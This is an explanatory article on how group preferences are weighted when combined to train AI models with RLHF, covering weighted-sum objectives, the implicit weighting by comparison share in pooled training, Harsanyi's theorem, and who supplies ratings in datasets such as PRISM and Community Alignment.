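# How to weight groups when their preferences are added up to train an AI model

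## Adding up group rewards to train one model

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers of the preferred kind. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An answer that suits one group may put off another, so a developer who trains a single model for everyone has to combine the groups' preferences. The most common method in research on this problem is to score each answer as each group would, multiply each group's score by a weight, add up the results, and train the model to give answers with high totals.

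In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) ask developers to state whose preferences define success. Developers who use a weighted sum do this through their choice of weights. The weights can be proportional to each group's size (population weights), the same for every group (equal weights), or proportional to the number of judgments each group happened to supply (comparison-share weights). These three rules can produce three different models from the same people with the same preferences.

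### From comparisons to a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model that can already write fluent text and train it further on good example answers. This model then writes pairs of answers to a range of prompts. People called raters pick the better answer in each pair, and each pick is one comparison.

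A comparison gives only an order, and training needs a number. To get from one to the other, developers assume that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that larger gaps in reward make raters' choices more predictable. The most popular form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it wins 88%.

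The reward model is a neural network that learns these numbers. Developers often build it from the language model itself, with an extra layer that outputs a single score. They adjust it until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the logistic loss, the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the total before averaging if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. Each comparison enters the average once, whoever made it, so a group that supplies more comparisons has more influence on the fitted scores.

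Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training should reach. So only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt matter, and a reward of 0.4 means nothing by itself.

### From a reward model to a policy

A policy, written π(y | x), is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The last stage of training looks for the policy that maximizes

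average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the new policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model.

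Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on the earlier model's answers, so its scores become unreliable for very different text. They also include it because the policy otherwise tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The standard approach maximizes this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but targets the same optimum.

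### The weighted sum

All of this assumes one reward function. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, instead assume that each rater has their own. In one approach, they estimate each person's reward function from that person's comparisons, then merge the results into a single reward for training one policy. One person's comparisons may be too few to fit a good model, and one of their remedies is to sort people into clusters and fit one reward model per cluster.

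The group reward r_g(x, y) is a score that represents the preferences of group g. It is a simplification, since members of a group also disagree with each other, and r_g reduces their differing preferences to a single score before the groups are weighted.

The utilitarian objective is the weighted sum of the group rewards:

W(x, y) = Σ w_g r_g(x, y)

The weights w_g are positive or zero, and by convention they sum to 1. Training maximizes W instead of a single reward. Because W is a sum, one group's gain can offset another group's loss, and the weights set the rate. If group A has weight 0.6 and group B has weight 0.3, a one-point gain for A offsets a two-point loss for B.

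Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, report that nearly all earlier work on training with several rewards used a linear sum and typically assumed the weights were known. They study a wider family of formulas that protect groups with low rewards, including the extreme case where only the worst-off group counts.

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the target population, meaning the people whose preferences the model should reflect, is 60% group A, 30% group B and 10% group C. But A supplied 20% of the comparisons in the data, B 70% and C 10%. A prompt has three possible answers, X, Y and Z. Suppose also, for now, that the group rewards represent real utilities on a common scale.

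| Answer | Reward to A | Reward to B | Reward to C | W, population weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | W, comparison-share weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | W, equal weights (⅓ each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | **0.70** | 0.33 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | **0.60** |

Group A's favorite is X, group B's is Y, and group C's is Z. Z is also a passable second choice for groups A and B. X ranks first under population weights, Y under comparison-share weights, and Z under equal weights.

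Z's total is 0.4 + 0.6·w_C, regardless of how A and B split the remaining weight. Z wins only if neither A's weight nor B's is above that total. When C's weight is 0.1, Z's total is 0.46, so Z wins only if A's weight is between 0.44 and 0.46. With almost any imbalance between the two larger groups, the one with more weight decides the outcome. Raising C's weight to one third raises Z's total to 0.60, and the compromise can then win even when A and B have quite unequal weights.

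### What the best policy looks like

Because of the KL penalty, the trained model does not simply give the top-scoring answer every time. The policy that maximizes the objective has an exact formula, and its derivation is short. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The quantity to maximize is

Σ_y π(y) · [W(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since W(y) equals β log exp(W(y)/β), the expression in square brackets is the same as

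−β log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(W(y)/β)) ]

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1 over all answers. Let S be its sum, and let π_W(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(W(y)/β) / S. The whole objective then becomes

β log S − β · KL(π ‖ π_W)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is π_W itself:

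π_W(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( Σ w_g r_g(x, y) / β )

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same approach for a single reward, and new methods such as *FestDPO* (2026) still start from the formula. Real training only approximates this policy because it uses estimated rewards and a network of limited size.

Now suppose that each group could have a model to itself, trained with the same reference model and the same β. Group g's own best policy would be π_g ∝ π_ref · exp(r_g/β). Raise each of these policies to the power w_g and multiply them together. The reference model then appears with the exponent Σ w_g, which is 1, and the exponentials combine into exp(Σ w_g r_g/β). The product is therefore proportional to the policy that maximizes the utilitarian objective:

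π_W(y | x) ∝ Π π_g(y | x)^(w_g)

The shared model is the weighted geometric mean of the models each group would have chosen alone, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. Xiong and Singh credit this result to a 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues, who used it to combine trained models as they generate an answer. This method lets a developer change the weighting without retraining.

A group's weight is therefore an exponent on the odds that a model trained on that group's rewards alone would give. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives X, Y and Z equal probability, a model trained only on group A's rewards would favor X over Z by about 403 to 1. One trained only on B's would favor Z over X by about 55 to 1, and one trained only on C's would favor Z by about 22,000 to 1. Under population weights these odds become 403^0.6 ≈ 37 in favor of X, against 55^0.3 ≈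 3.3 and 22,000^0.1 ≈ 2.7 in favor of Z. Dividing the first number by the other two leaves X ahead of Z by about 4 to 1. C's preference is by far the most lopsided, but it has the least effect on the result because its exponent is only 0.1.

The full probabilities under each set of weights are:

| Weights | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Comparison-share | 1% | 91% | 8% |
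| Equal | 6% | 6% | 88% |

The result also depends on β. With β = 1, the penalty is ten times as heavy, and population weights give X 38%, Z 33% and Y 28%, fairly close to the reference model's even split. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so the overall size of the weights helps set how far the model may drift from the reference model, and only their ratios reflect a decision about the groups.

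Instead of taking a geometric mean, a developer could have the groups take turns, picking one at random with probability equal to its weight and answering as that group's own model would. Under population weights, this would give X 60% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10%. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) studies planners whose choice probabilities are a weighted average of individuals' choice probabilities, and notes that such averages require no common scale of utility. But taking turns largely ignores that every group finds Z tolerable. The utilitarian policy gives Z nearly twice as much probability, because A and B each get a reward of 0.4 from Z.

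### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Why should anyone add preferences up in the first place? The best-known argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His theorem, which Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, published, concerns choices between lotteries, that is, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A clear modern statement of the conditions comes from Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*:

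- Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies expected utility theory. One can attach a number to every outcome so that the individual ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average.
- The overall ranking, the one that expresses what is better for society, satisfies expected utility theory too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

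If all three hold, the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann ranks apples somewhere in between, and Bob ranks strawberries somewhere in between. The example compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same half chance of the same fruit in both tosses, so neither has a reason to prefer one, and by the Pareto condition the two tosses are equally good overall.

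Under expected utility theory, that equality lets us add social values. If we set the social value of two coconuts at 0 and of two bananas at 1, the social value of apple-and-strawberry must equal the value of Ann's apple with a coconut for Bob plus the value of Bob's strawberry with a coconut for Ann. When Bob's coconut stays fixed, only Ann's interests are affected, so the social value of her apple is her own utility for it times a constant w. Likewise, the social value of Bob's strawberry is his utility for it times a constant v. The social value of apple-and-strawberry is therefore w times Ann's utility plus v times Bob's.

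The constant w is the social value of the outcome in which Ann gets her banana and Bob gets his coconut. The three conditions don't determine w. A society could set it at 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for Bob, or at 0.5, and satisfy all three conditions either way. Peitler and Schlag (2024) also write in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi did not identify the weights. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi against other criticisms, accepts that his theorems establish at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

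The units of each person's utility are arbitrary, so doubling all of Ann's numbers and halving her weight leaves every social ranking unchanged. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this to fold the weights into the utilities, which makes the formula look like an unweighted sum. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. The same problem arises with the scales of separately trained group reward models.

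Theorists add an assumption to get equal weights. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) use anonymity, which means that swapping utility levels between people must not change the social value. Peitler and Schlag also assume anonymity and add conditions on which other options may influence a comparison. Their result is a sum in which each person's worst option counts 0 and best option counts 1.

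The running example already has that form, since every group's rewards run from 0 to 1. But anonymity does not settle the weights, because someone still has to decide whether it applies to groups or to people. If it applies to the three groups, they get equal weights and Z comes first. If it applies to people, and the members of each group share its rewards, each person counts once, so the groups get population weights and X comes first. Neither reading leads to comparison-share weights.

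The theorem may also be a poor fit for training AI models. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how AI researchers have used it to justify adding up preferences, and notes that it requires everyone to hold the same beliefs. Raters who disagree about the facts behind an answer do not meet this requirement. Greaves also records objections to the Pareto condition, for instance from people who think equality is valuable in itself. Small departures from the Pareto condition matter less, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that nearly satisfying it still yields something close to a weighted sum.

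Harsanyi's utilities come from how people rank gambles, whereas the Bradley–Terry rewards in RLHF come from how consistently raters pick one answer over another. His theorem about utilities therefore does not automatically justify adding up these rewards. It seems safer to treat the theorem as a reason to take weighted sums seriously than as proof that training should use them.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite Harsanyi as their reason for considering only weighted sums of utilities, and they assume that a social planner supplies the weights. They add that standard RLHF largely avoids the question of how to combine conflicting preferences, because it trains on everyone's comparisons pooled together.

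## How pooled training weights groups by their share of comparisons

Pooled training fits one reward model, or one policy, to everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them. The training loss is an average over comparisons, so each group is weighted by its share of the comparisons, even though nobody sets these weights.

### Splitting the loss by group

Let n be the total number of comparisons, n_g the number from group g, and ℓ_i the logistic loss on comparison i. Training minimizes

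L = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i

The order of the terms makes no difference to the sum, so they can be sorted by group. Write L_g for the average loss on group g's comparisons alone. Group g's terms then add up to n_g · L_g, and the whole loss becomes

L = Σ_g (n_g/n) · L_g

This identity is exact and needs no assumption about how people choose. It also holds for DPO, whose loss is an average over comparisons too. The fraction n_g/n, the group's comparison share, acts as an implicit weight on that group's loss.

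In the running example, suppose an adjustment to the reward model would lower B's average loss by 0.1, raise A's by 0.3 and leave C's unchanged. With comparison shares of 20% for A and 70% for B, the total loss changes by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.1 = −0.01, so training favors the adjustment. With population weights of 60% for A and 30% for B, the total loss would change by 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.15, so training would favor the opposite adjustment.

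The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters, splits in the same way: ∇L = Σ_g (n_g/n) · ∇L_g. Training usually uses small random batches, and a batch of 100 comparisons from the example contains on average 20 from A, 70 from B and 10 from C. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) note in *MixDPO* that, as a result, a weak preference that appears often in the data can outweigh a strong one that appears rarely.

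A group's influence on training also depends on how well the model predicts its choices. If the model gives probability p to the choice a rater made, the gradient from that comparison is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.05 for a choice that the model predicted with 95% probability and 0.80 for one that it gave only 20%. Each comparison from a small group that the model serves badly therefore affects training more than one from a large group that it serves well. Training settles where the groups' gradients cancel, usually somewhere short of the larger group's ideal.

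### Where the number of comparisons comes from

The number of comparisons from a group is a product of three factors:

n_g = raters recruited × tasks per rater × pairs per task

A task here means one prompt with a set of answers to judge. Choosing between two answers gives one pair. Ranking K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Picking the best of four gives 3 pairs, because the chosen answer is ranked above each of the other three but those three aren't ranked against each other.

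Each factor can change a group's weight. The table shows one way the running example could have come about. The developer recruited 100 raters in exact proportion to the target population, and every rater did roughly the same number of tasks. But A's raters compared two answers at a time, B's ranked four, and C's picked the best of four.

| Group | Raters | Tasks per rater | Pairs per task | Comparisons | Share of comparisons | Share if every task counts once | Share if every rater counts once |
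|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 1 | 720 | 20% | 57% | 60% |
| B | 30 | 14 | 6 | 2,520 | 70% | 33% | 30% |
| C | 10 | 12 | 3 | 360 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

So a representative pool of raters does not guarantee representative weights. A difference in the rating interface, which a developer might introduce to save money, can alone make a group with 30% of the raters account for 70% of the loss.

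Developers can remove the last factor, the number of pairs per ranking, by changing the loss. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt. They divided the loss on each ranking by its number of pairs and kept all of its pairs together in one training step, so a ranking of nine answers counted no more than a ranking of four. They did this because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass when they shuffled all pairs into one dataset. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) goes further and divides by each rater's total number of comparisons, which also removes the number of tasks from the weights.

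Without such a correction, the weights can depend on something as incidental as how long people like to chat. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants scored up to four answers to their opening message and two answers to each later message. With four opening answers and no tied scores, turning all the scores into pairs gives 6 pairs for the opening turn and 1 for each later turn. A two-turn conversation then counts for 7 pairs and a ten-turn conversation for 15. Kirk and colleagues asked for conversations of 2 to 10 turns, so a talkative participant could have about twice the weight of a terse one with the same number of conversations.

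### The weights differ by topic

Group g's weight in the loss as a whole is its overall share of the comparisons, n_g/n. Its local weight on a particular topic t is its share of the comparisons on that topic, n_{g,t}/n_t, where n_t is the number of comparisons on topic t and n_{g,t} is the number of those from group g. The overall share averages these local weights in proportion to the number of comparisons on each topic, so it can hide large differences between topics.

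Suppose 400 of the 3,600 comparisons in the table concern religion, and 300 of these come from A, 100 from C and none from B. A then has 75% of the weight on religion and B has none, although B has 70% of the weight overall. On all other topics together, B has 79% and A has 13%. A developer who looked only at the overall shares would misjudge who shapes the model's answers about religion.

Topics are never fully separate, because one network scores all prompts and applies what it learned on one topic to others. If B's raters reward short answers to coding questions, the reward model may favor short answers to religious questions too. The groups' effective weights on a topic therefore lie between their shares of the comparisons on that topic and their shares overall, and depend on how similarly the network represents the topics.

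Kirk and colleagues found that groups differ in what they ask about. They let their 1,500 participants choose their own subjects and sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. For each group and topic, they computed an over-representation factor, which is the group's share of the prompts on that topic divided by its expected share. For example, a group expected to write 30% of the prompts on a topic has a factor of 1.5 if it wrote 45% of them. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did.

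These differences are real but moderate. Only 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level. When Kirk and colleagues looked at small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% of the clusters were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. One cluster on whether God exists, for example, had seven religious and seven irreligious participants. In PRISM, then, local weights probably differ from the overall shares on some sensitive topics, though no group is likely to be absent from most of them.

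A developer can also even out the local weights by assigning prompts to participants. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) compares PRISM with the Community Alignment dataset, where 19,981 of the 26,521 English conversations started from one of 560 preset prompts. If every group receives the same prompts at the same rates, each group's local share at the opening turn matches its overall share. InstructGPT's developers addressed a different imbalance. To keep any single customer's interests from dominating the mix of topics, they accepted at most 200 prompts per customer account, out of about 33,000 for training the reward model.

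### The pooled model learns a mixture

The identity gives the weights on the losses. A result by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describes what the model then learns. They write η(u) for the probability that a judgment comes from group u, which in a pooled dataset is the group's comparison share, and p_u for the probability that a member of group u prefers the first answer in a pair to the second. The fitted preference is

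p* = Σ_u η(u) · p_u

To see why, consider one pair of answers, and let q be the fraction of its comparisons that favor the first answer. If the model gives the first answer a probability p of being preferred, those comparisons pull p up with total strength q(1 − p), and the rest pull it down with strength (1 − q)p. The two cancel when p = q, and q is the average of the groups' preference rates, weighted by how many of the comparisons each group supplied. Chakraborty and colleagues reach the same conclusion by rewriting the loss as a KL divergence between the mixture and the model's predictions.

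In the running example, members of A prefer X to Y with probability σ(1) = 73%, members of B with probability 27%, and members of C with probability 50%. Under the comparison shares, the fitted probability is 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 38%, so the reward model scores Y above X. If comparisons were in proportion to population, the same preferences would give 57%, and the reward model would score X above Y.

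The match is exact only if a single reward function can reproduce the mixture for every pair, as Chakraborty and colleagues assume. The mixture averages choice probabilities rather than utilities, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the pooled fit gives extra influence to people whose choices are uncertain. The average is also taken over raters, and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out that modeling the average opinion makes sense only if the raters represent the people who will use the model.

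How far is the mixture from what one group wants? With only two groups, u and v, the answer follows directly from the formula:

p* − p_u = (1 − η(u)) · (p_v − p_u)

A group with 10% of the comparisons sees the fitted preference end up 90% of the way from its own view to the other group's. Chakraborty and colleagues extend this to any number of groups and translate it into a statement about the reward model's parameters. Let φ* be the parameters that fit the mixture and φ_u* those that fit group u alone. Then

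‖φ* − φ_u*‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η(u)) / 4D

The left side is the reward mismatch for group u. The number D is an upper limit on the size of the features the reward model uses to compute its scores. The number ε measures how distinctive group u is. For some other group j, ε is the distance between u's preferences and j's, minus the largest distance between j and any group except u. The proof first shows that the mixture must differ from u's preferences by at least ε(1 − η(u)), and then uses the fact that there is a limit to how fast predicted preferences can change as the parameters change.

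The lower bound on the mismatch grows as the group's share shrinks, but the actual mismatch may be larger than the bound. The bound applies only when ε is positive, which means that the group is further from j than any other group is. The "minority" in the proof is the most distinctive group, which need not be small.

Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the alignment gap, which is how much reward group u loses under the pooled policy compared with a policy trained for u alone. They call this bound an impossibility result for training with a single reward. The published bound is proportional to ε(1 − η(u)). However, the derivation starts from the square of the reward mismatch, so it supports only a bound proportional to ε²(1 − η(u))². This bound is weaker because ε(1 − η(u)) is at most 1, but it still grows as the group's share falls.

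### Changing the ratio of two groups

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect on Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters, one instructed to choose answers that an elementary school student could easily understand and the other to choose answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They varied the ratio of users in the two groups, trained a single reward model on the pooled comparisons, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices correctly. Tulu2-7B and GPT-4 both date from 2023, so the exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

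| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Published total | Average weighted by comparison share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Minority accuracy drops by 0.216 between 1:1 and 2:1, but only by another 0.068 between 2:1 and 10:1. This is probably because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score. Under the mixture formula, if two groups disagree about a pair with equal strength, any majority is enough to put its own answer first, and a larger majority mostly makes the model more confident. On pairs where the groups disagree, the reward model then predicts the reverse of the minority's choice, so minority accuracy can fall below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

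The mixture does not explain everything in the table. The majority gained only 0.048 between 1:1 and 10:1, while the minority lost 0.284. If both groups judged the same pairs, changing the weights alone would produce equal gains and losses on the pairs they disagree on. The table has no error bars, so part of the difference may be noise.

Judging a weighting also requires choosing how to weight the groups in the evaluation. The published total is the plain mean of the two groups' accuracies, which gives the groups equal weight at every ratio. By that measure, the reward model gets much worse, falling from 0.686 at 1:1 to 0.568 at 10:1. The last column weights each group by its share of the comparisons, assuming every user supplied the same number. By that measure, the 10:1 model, at 0.689, is as good as the 1:1 model. A developer who holds out a random tenth of the pooled data for testing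 computes this second kind of average, and would see no sign that the minority's accuracy had fallen to 0.42.

The trained policies showed the same pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 test instructions, for this pair of groups and two others (concise against informative answers, and friendly against unfriendly ones). With equal numbers of users, the policies beat the original model by the minority's standard in 52% to 54% of comparisons. At 10:1, they beat it in 54% to 56% by the majority's standard but only 45% to 46% by the minority's, so training had made the model slightly worse for the minority. With 50 instructions, a difference this size in any one pair could easily be chance, but all three pairs moved in the same direction.

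### Later evidence

The closest recent counterpart is in *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026). On DSP, a benchmark of preference styles, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 78.76% of the majority's choices and 31.47% of the minority's. On a second benchmark, Personal-LLM, the figures were 87.88% and 56.67%. *PAFO* reports an overall accuracy of 71.67% on DSP, which corresponds to weights of 85% for the majority and 15% for the minority. Weighting the two groups equally, as Chakraborty and colleagues did, would give 55%.

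Zhao and colleagues also tested reward models that receive information about the individual user and could in principle learn different preferences for different people. Two of these did hardly better for the DSP minority, at 30.91% and 33.73%, but a third reached 69.67%. They attribute the low scores to common preferences still supplying more frequent and consistent gradients, so a model able to serve a minority may still not learn to.

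These results compare groups at one fixed ratio, so the gap might arise partly because the minority's preferences are harder to learn. *MaxMin-RLHF* rules this out for its own groups, since the minority did slightly better than the majority when the ratio was 1:1. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) also compares balanced with unbalanced data in reinforcement learning tasks outside language. When one preference had ten times as much data as the others, policies that relied mainly on the learned reward did well on tasks that matched the dominant preference and worse on the rest.

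Evidence from human raters is less controlled but supports the same conclusion. Imai and colleagues trained a small Llama model with DPO on PRISM and on Community Alignment, then measured how much more probability it gave to the answers raters chose than to those they rejected. This difference tended to be below average for education groups with few comparisons, whether the average counted every comparison equally or every group equally. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) likewise finds that a pooled reward model fails to capture the preferences of users who differ from the majority.

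Groups with equal shares of the comparisons can still get unequal results. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model predicted 56.2% of one group's choices and only 41.2% and 40.3% of the others'. By design, the groups were the same size and did about the same number of tasks, so the gap must have some cause other than a majority dominating minorities, which is how the paper describes it. For example, one group's preferences may have been easier for a simple model to represent.

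Scarce data can also hurt a group when its comparisons are not pooled with those of other groups. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, trained a separate reward model for each of two groups and then trained the policy for whichever group was worse off, so comparison shares no longer set the weights. In a task about writing film reviews, the minority's average score still fell from 0.673 when it supplied 20% of the data to 0.590 when it supplied 1%. On mathematics problems the score did not fall steadily with the share, but it was also lower at 1% than at 20%. Scores fell because a reward model trained on few comparisons estimates the group's preferences poorly, and giving the group a larger weight would not add comparisons.

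## Who supplies the comparisons in real datasets

A group's share of the comparisons usually results from choices developers make for speed, cost or data quality. Recruitment determines who can rate, and pay and task limits determine how much each person contributes. Developers then choose which answers raters see and which judgments to keep, which can further reduce a group's influence.

### Recruitment

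For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. They screened candidates on how often their answer rankings and flags for sensitive text matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75%. OpenAI could not legally apply demographic quotas in hiring, so it instead asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech. Only 19 people answered a later demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

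The make-up of this pool may have mattered less than these figures suggest, because the contractors followed written instructions and tried to work out what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors left out of training, compared with 72.4% for those included. But all five groups had passed the same screening, so the test did not measure how well the models would predict the choices of people who had been screened out.

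For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues sought a broad range of participants and asked them for their own opinions. They recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid participants for studies. They set quotas of 300 people each for the United Kingdom and the United States, matching census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Outside those two countries, most of Prolific's workers are in Europe and North America, so they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of places. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38.

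Even so, the two census samples make up about 40% of PRISM's participants, and 99% of the text is in English. Kirk and colleagues describe the sample as still skewed toward White, Western and educated people. Some of its regional groups are also much narrower than their names suggest. For example, 94% of the participants from the Middle East are from Israel. Weighting can't add people who weren't recruited, so a developer who gave the Middle East more weight would mostly be giving Israelis more weight.

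Kirk and colleagues also tested how recruitment affects the choice of a model. They let random panels of participants pick their favorite of 21 language models, then measured how well each pick suited other people. In the US sample, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than panels of 100 people drawn from everyone. Panels of 100 White participants appeared to make slightly better choices overall but worse ones for non-White participants, so a developer who checked only the average would have preferred the less representative panel.

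Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries in more depth. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Of these people, 2,215 belong to subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

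A dataset can be balanced within each country and still give countries unequal weight. *PLURAL* (2026) counts 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil in the part of Community Alignment where raters wrote their own prompts. Pooled training on these rows would give India about 1.7 times Brazil's weight, whereas the ratio would be 1 under equal weights and about 7 under population weights. The newer multi-country dataset introduced in *PLURAL* has 18,096 rows from India and 18,157 from Brazil, so weighting these two countries by their share of comparisons is almost the same as weighting them equally.

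### Comparisons per person

Anthropic collected the early data described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) by inviting US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data. To save effort, Anthropic reviewed only those 20 or so, judging them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept the best for the rest of the project. How much workers produced early on therefore helped determine whether they could continue.

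The later pool had about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork. In a typical week, the MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of this pool's comparisons, so the average MTurk worker must have made four to six times as many as the average Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues say this happened because MTurk workers chose to take on more work and were paid per task, which rewarded quick conversations, while Upwork workers were paid by the hour.

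A small share of workers also produced most of Anthropic's red-team data, for which workers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the worse of two. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks from 324 US workers, about 50 of whom made about 80% of the attacks. That averages roughly 620 attacks for each of the 50 and 28 for each of the others.

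This concentration is normal for open-ended online work. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Hata, Krishna and colleagues studied three large image-labeling projects on MTurk, each with more than 2,000 workers. The most active 20% of workers did between 89% and 92% of the work. In the largest project, the top 1% of workers, about 27 people, averaged 5,455 tasks each and together did roughly a quarter of the total.

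The most active workers can also differ from the rest of the pool in age and gender. Hata and colleagues surveyed workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, and 73% of the 305 who replied were women. They report that these workers were older and more often female than MTurk workers in general. The tasks were not preference comparisons, so workers who supply those may not differ in the same direction. In Anthropic's pools, the age difference was reversed, with people aged 55 or over making up 16% of the 115 general workers who answered its survey but none of the 28 select workers who did.

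Chance can also distort the weights when a few people supply most of the data. Suppose 20 people do, drawn at random from a population in which 10% belong to group C. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 belongs to C, and a 13% chance that four or more do, in which case C's share of the 20 is at least twice its share of the population.

Limits on each person's work mostly prevent a few people from supplying a large share of the comparisons. Kirk and colleagues asked every participant for six conversations. Community Alignment allowed more variation. Its median rater completed 26 conversations, and its most active rater completed 249. With at most four comparisons per conversation, the most active rater supplied no more than 0.4% of the dataset.

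| Data | Number of raters | Most active raters | Average share of the data for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early comparisons | Not stated | About 20 people, 80% | 4% |
| Anthropic, red-team attacks | 324 | About 50 people, 80% | 1.6% |
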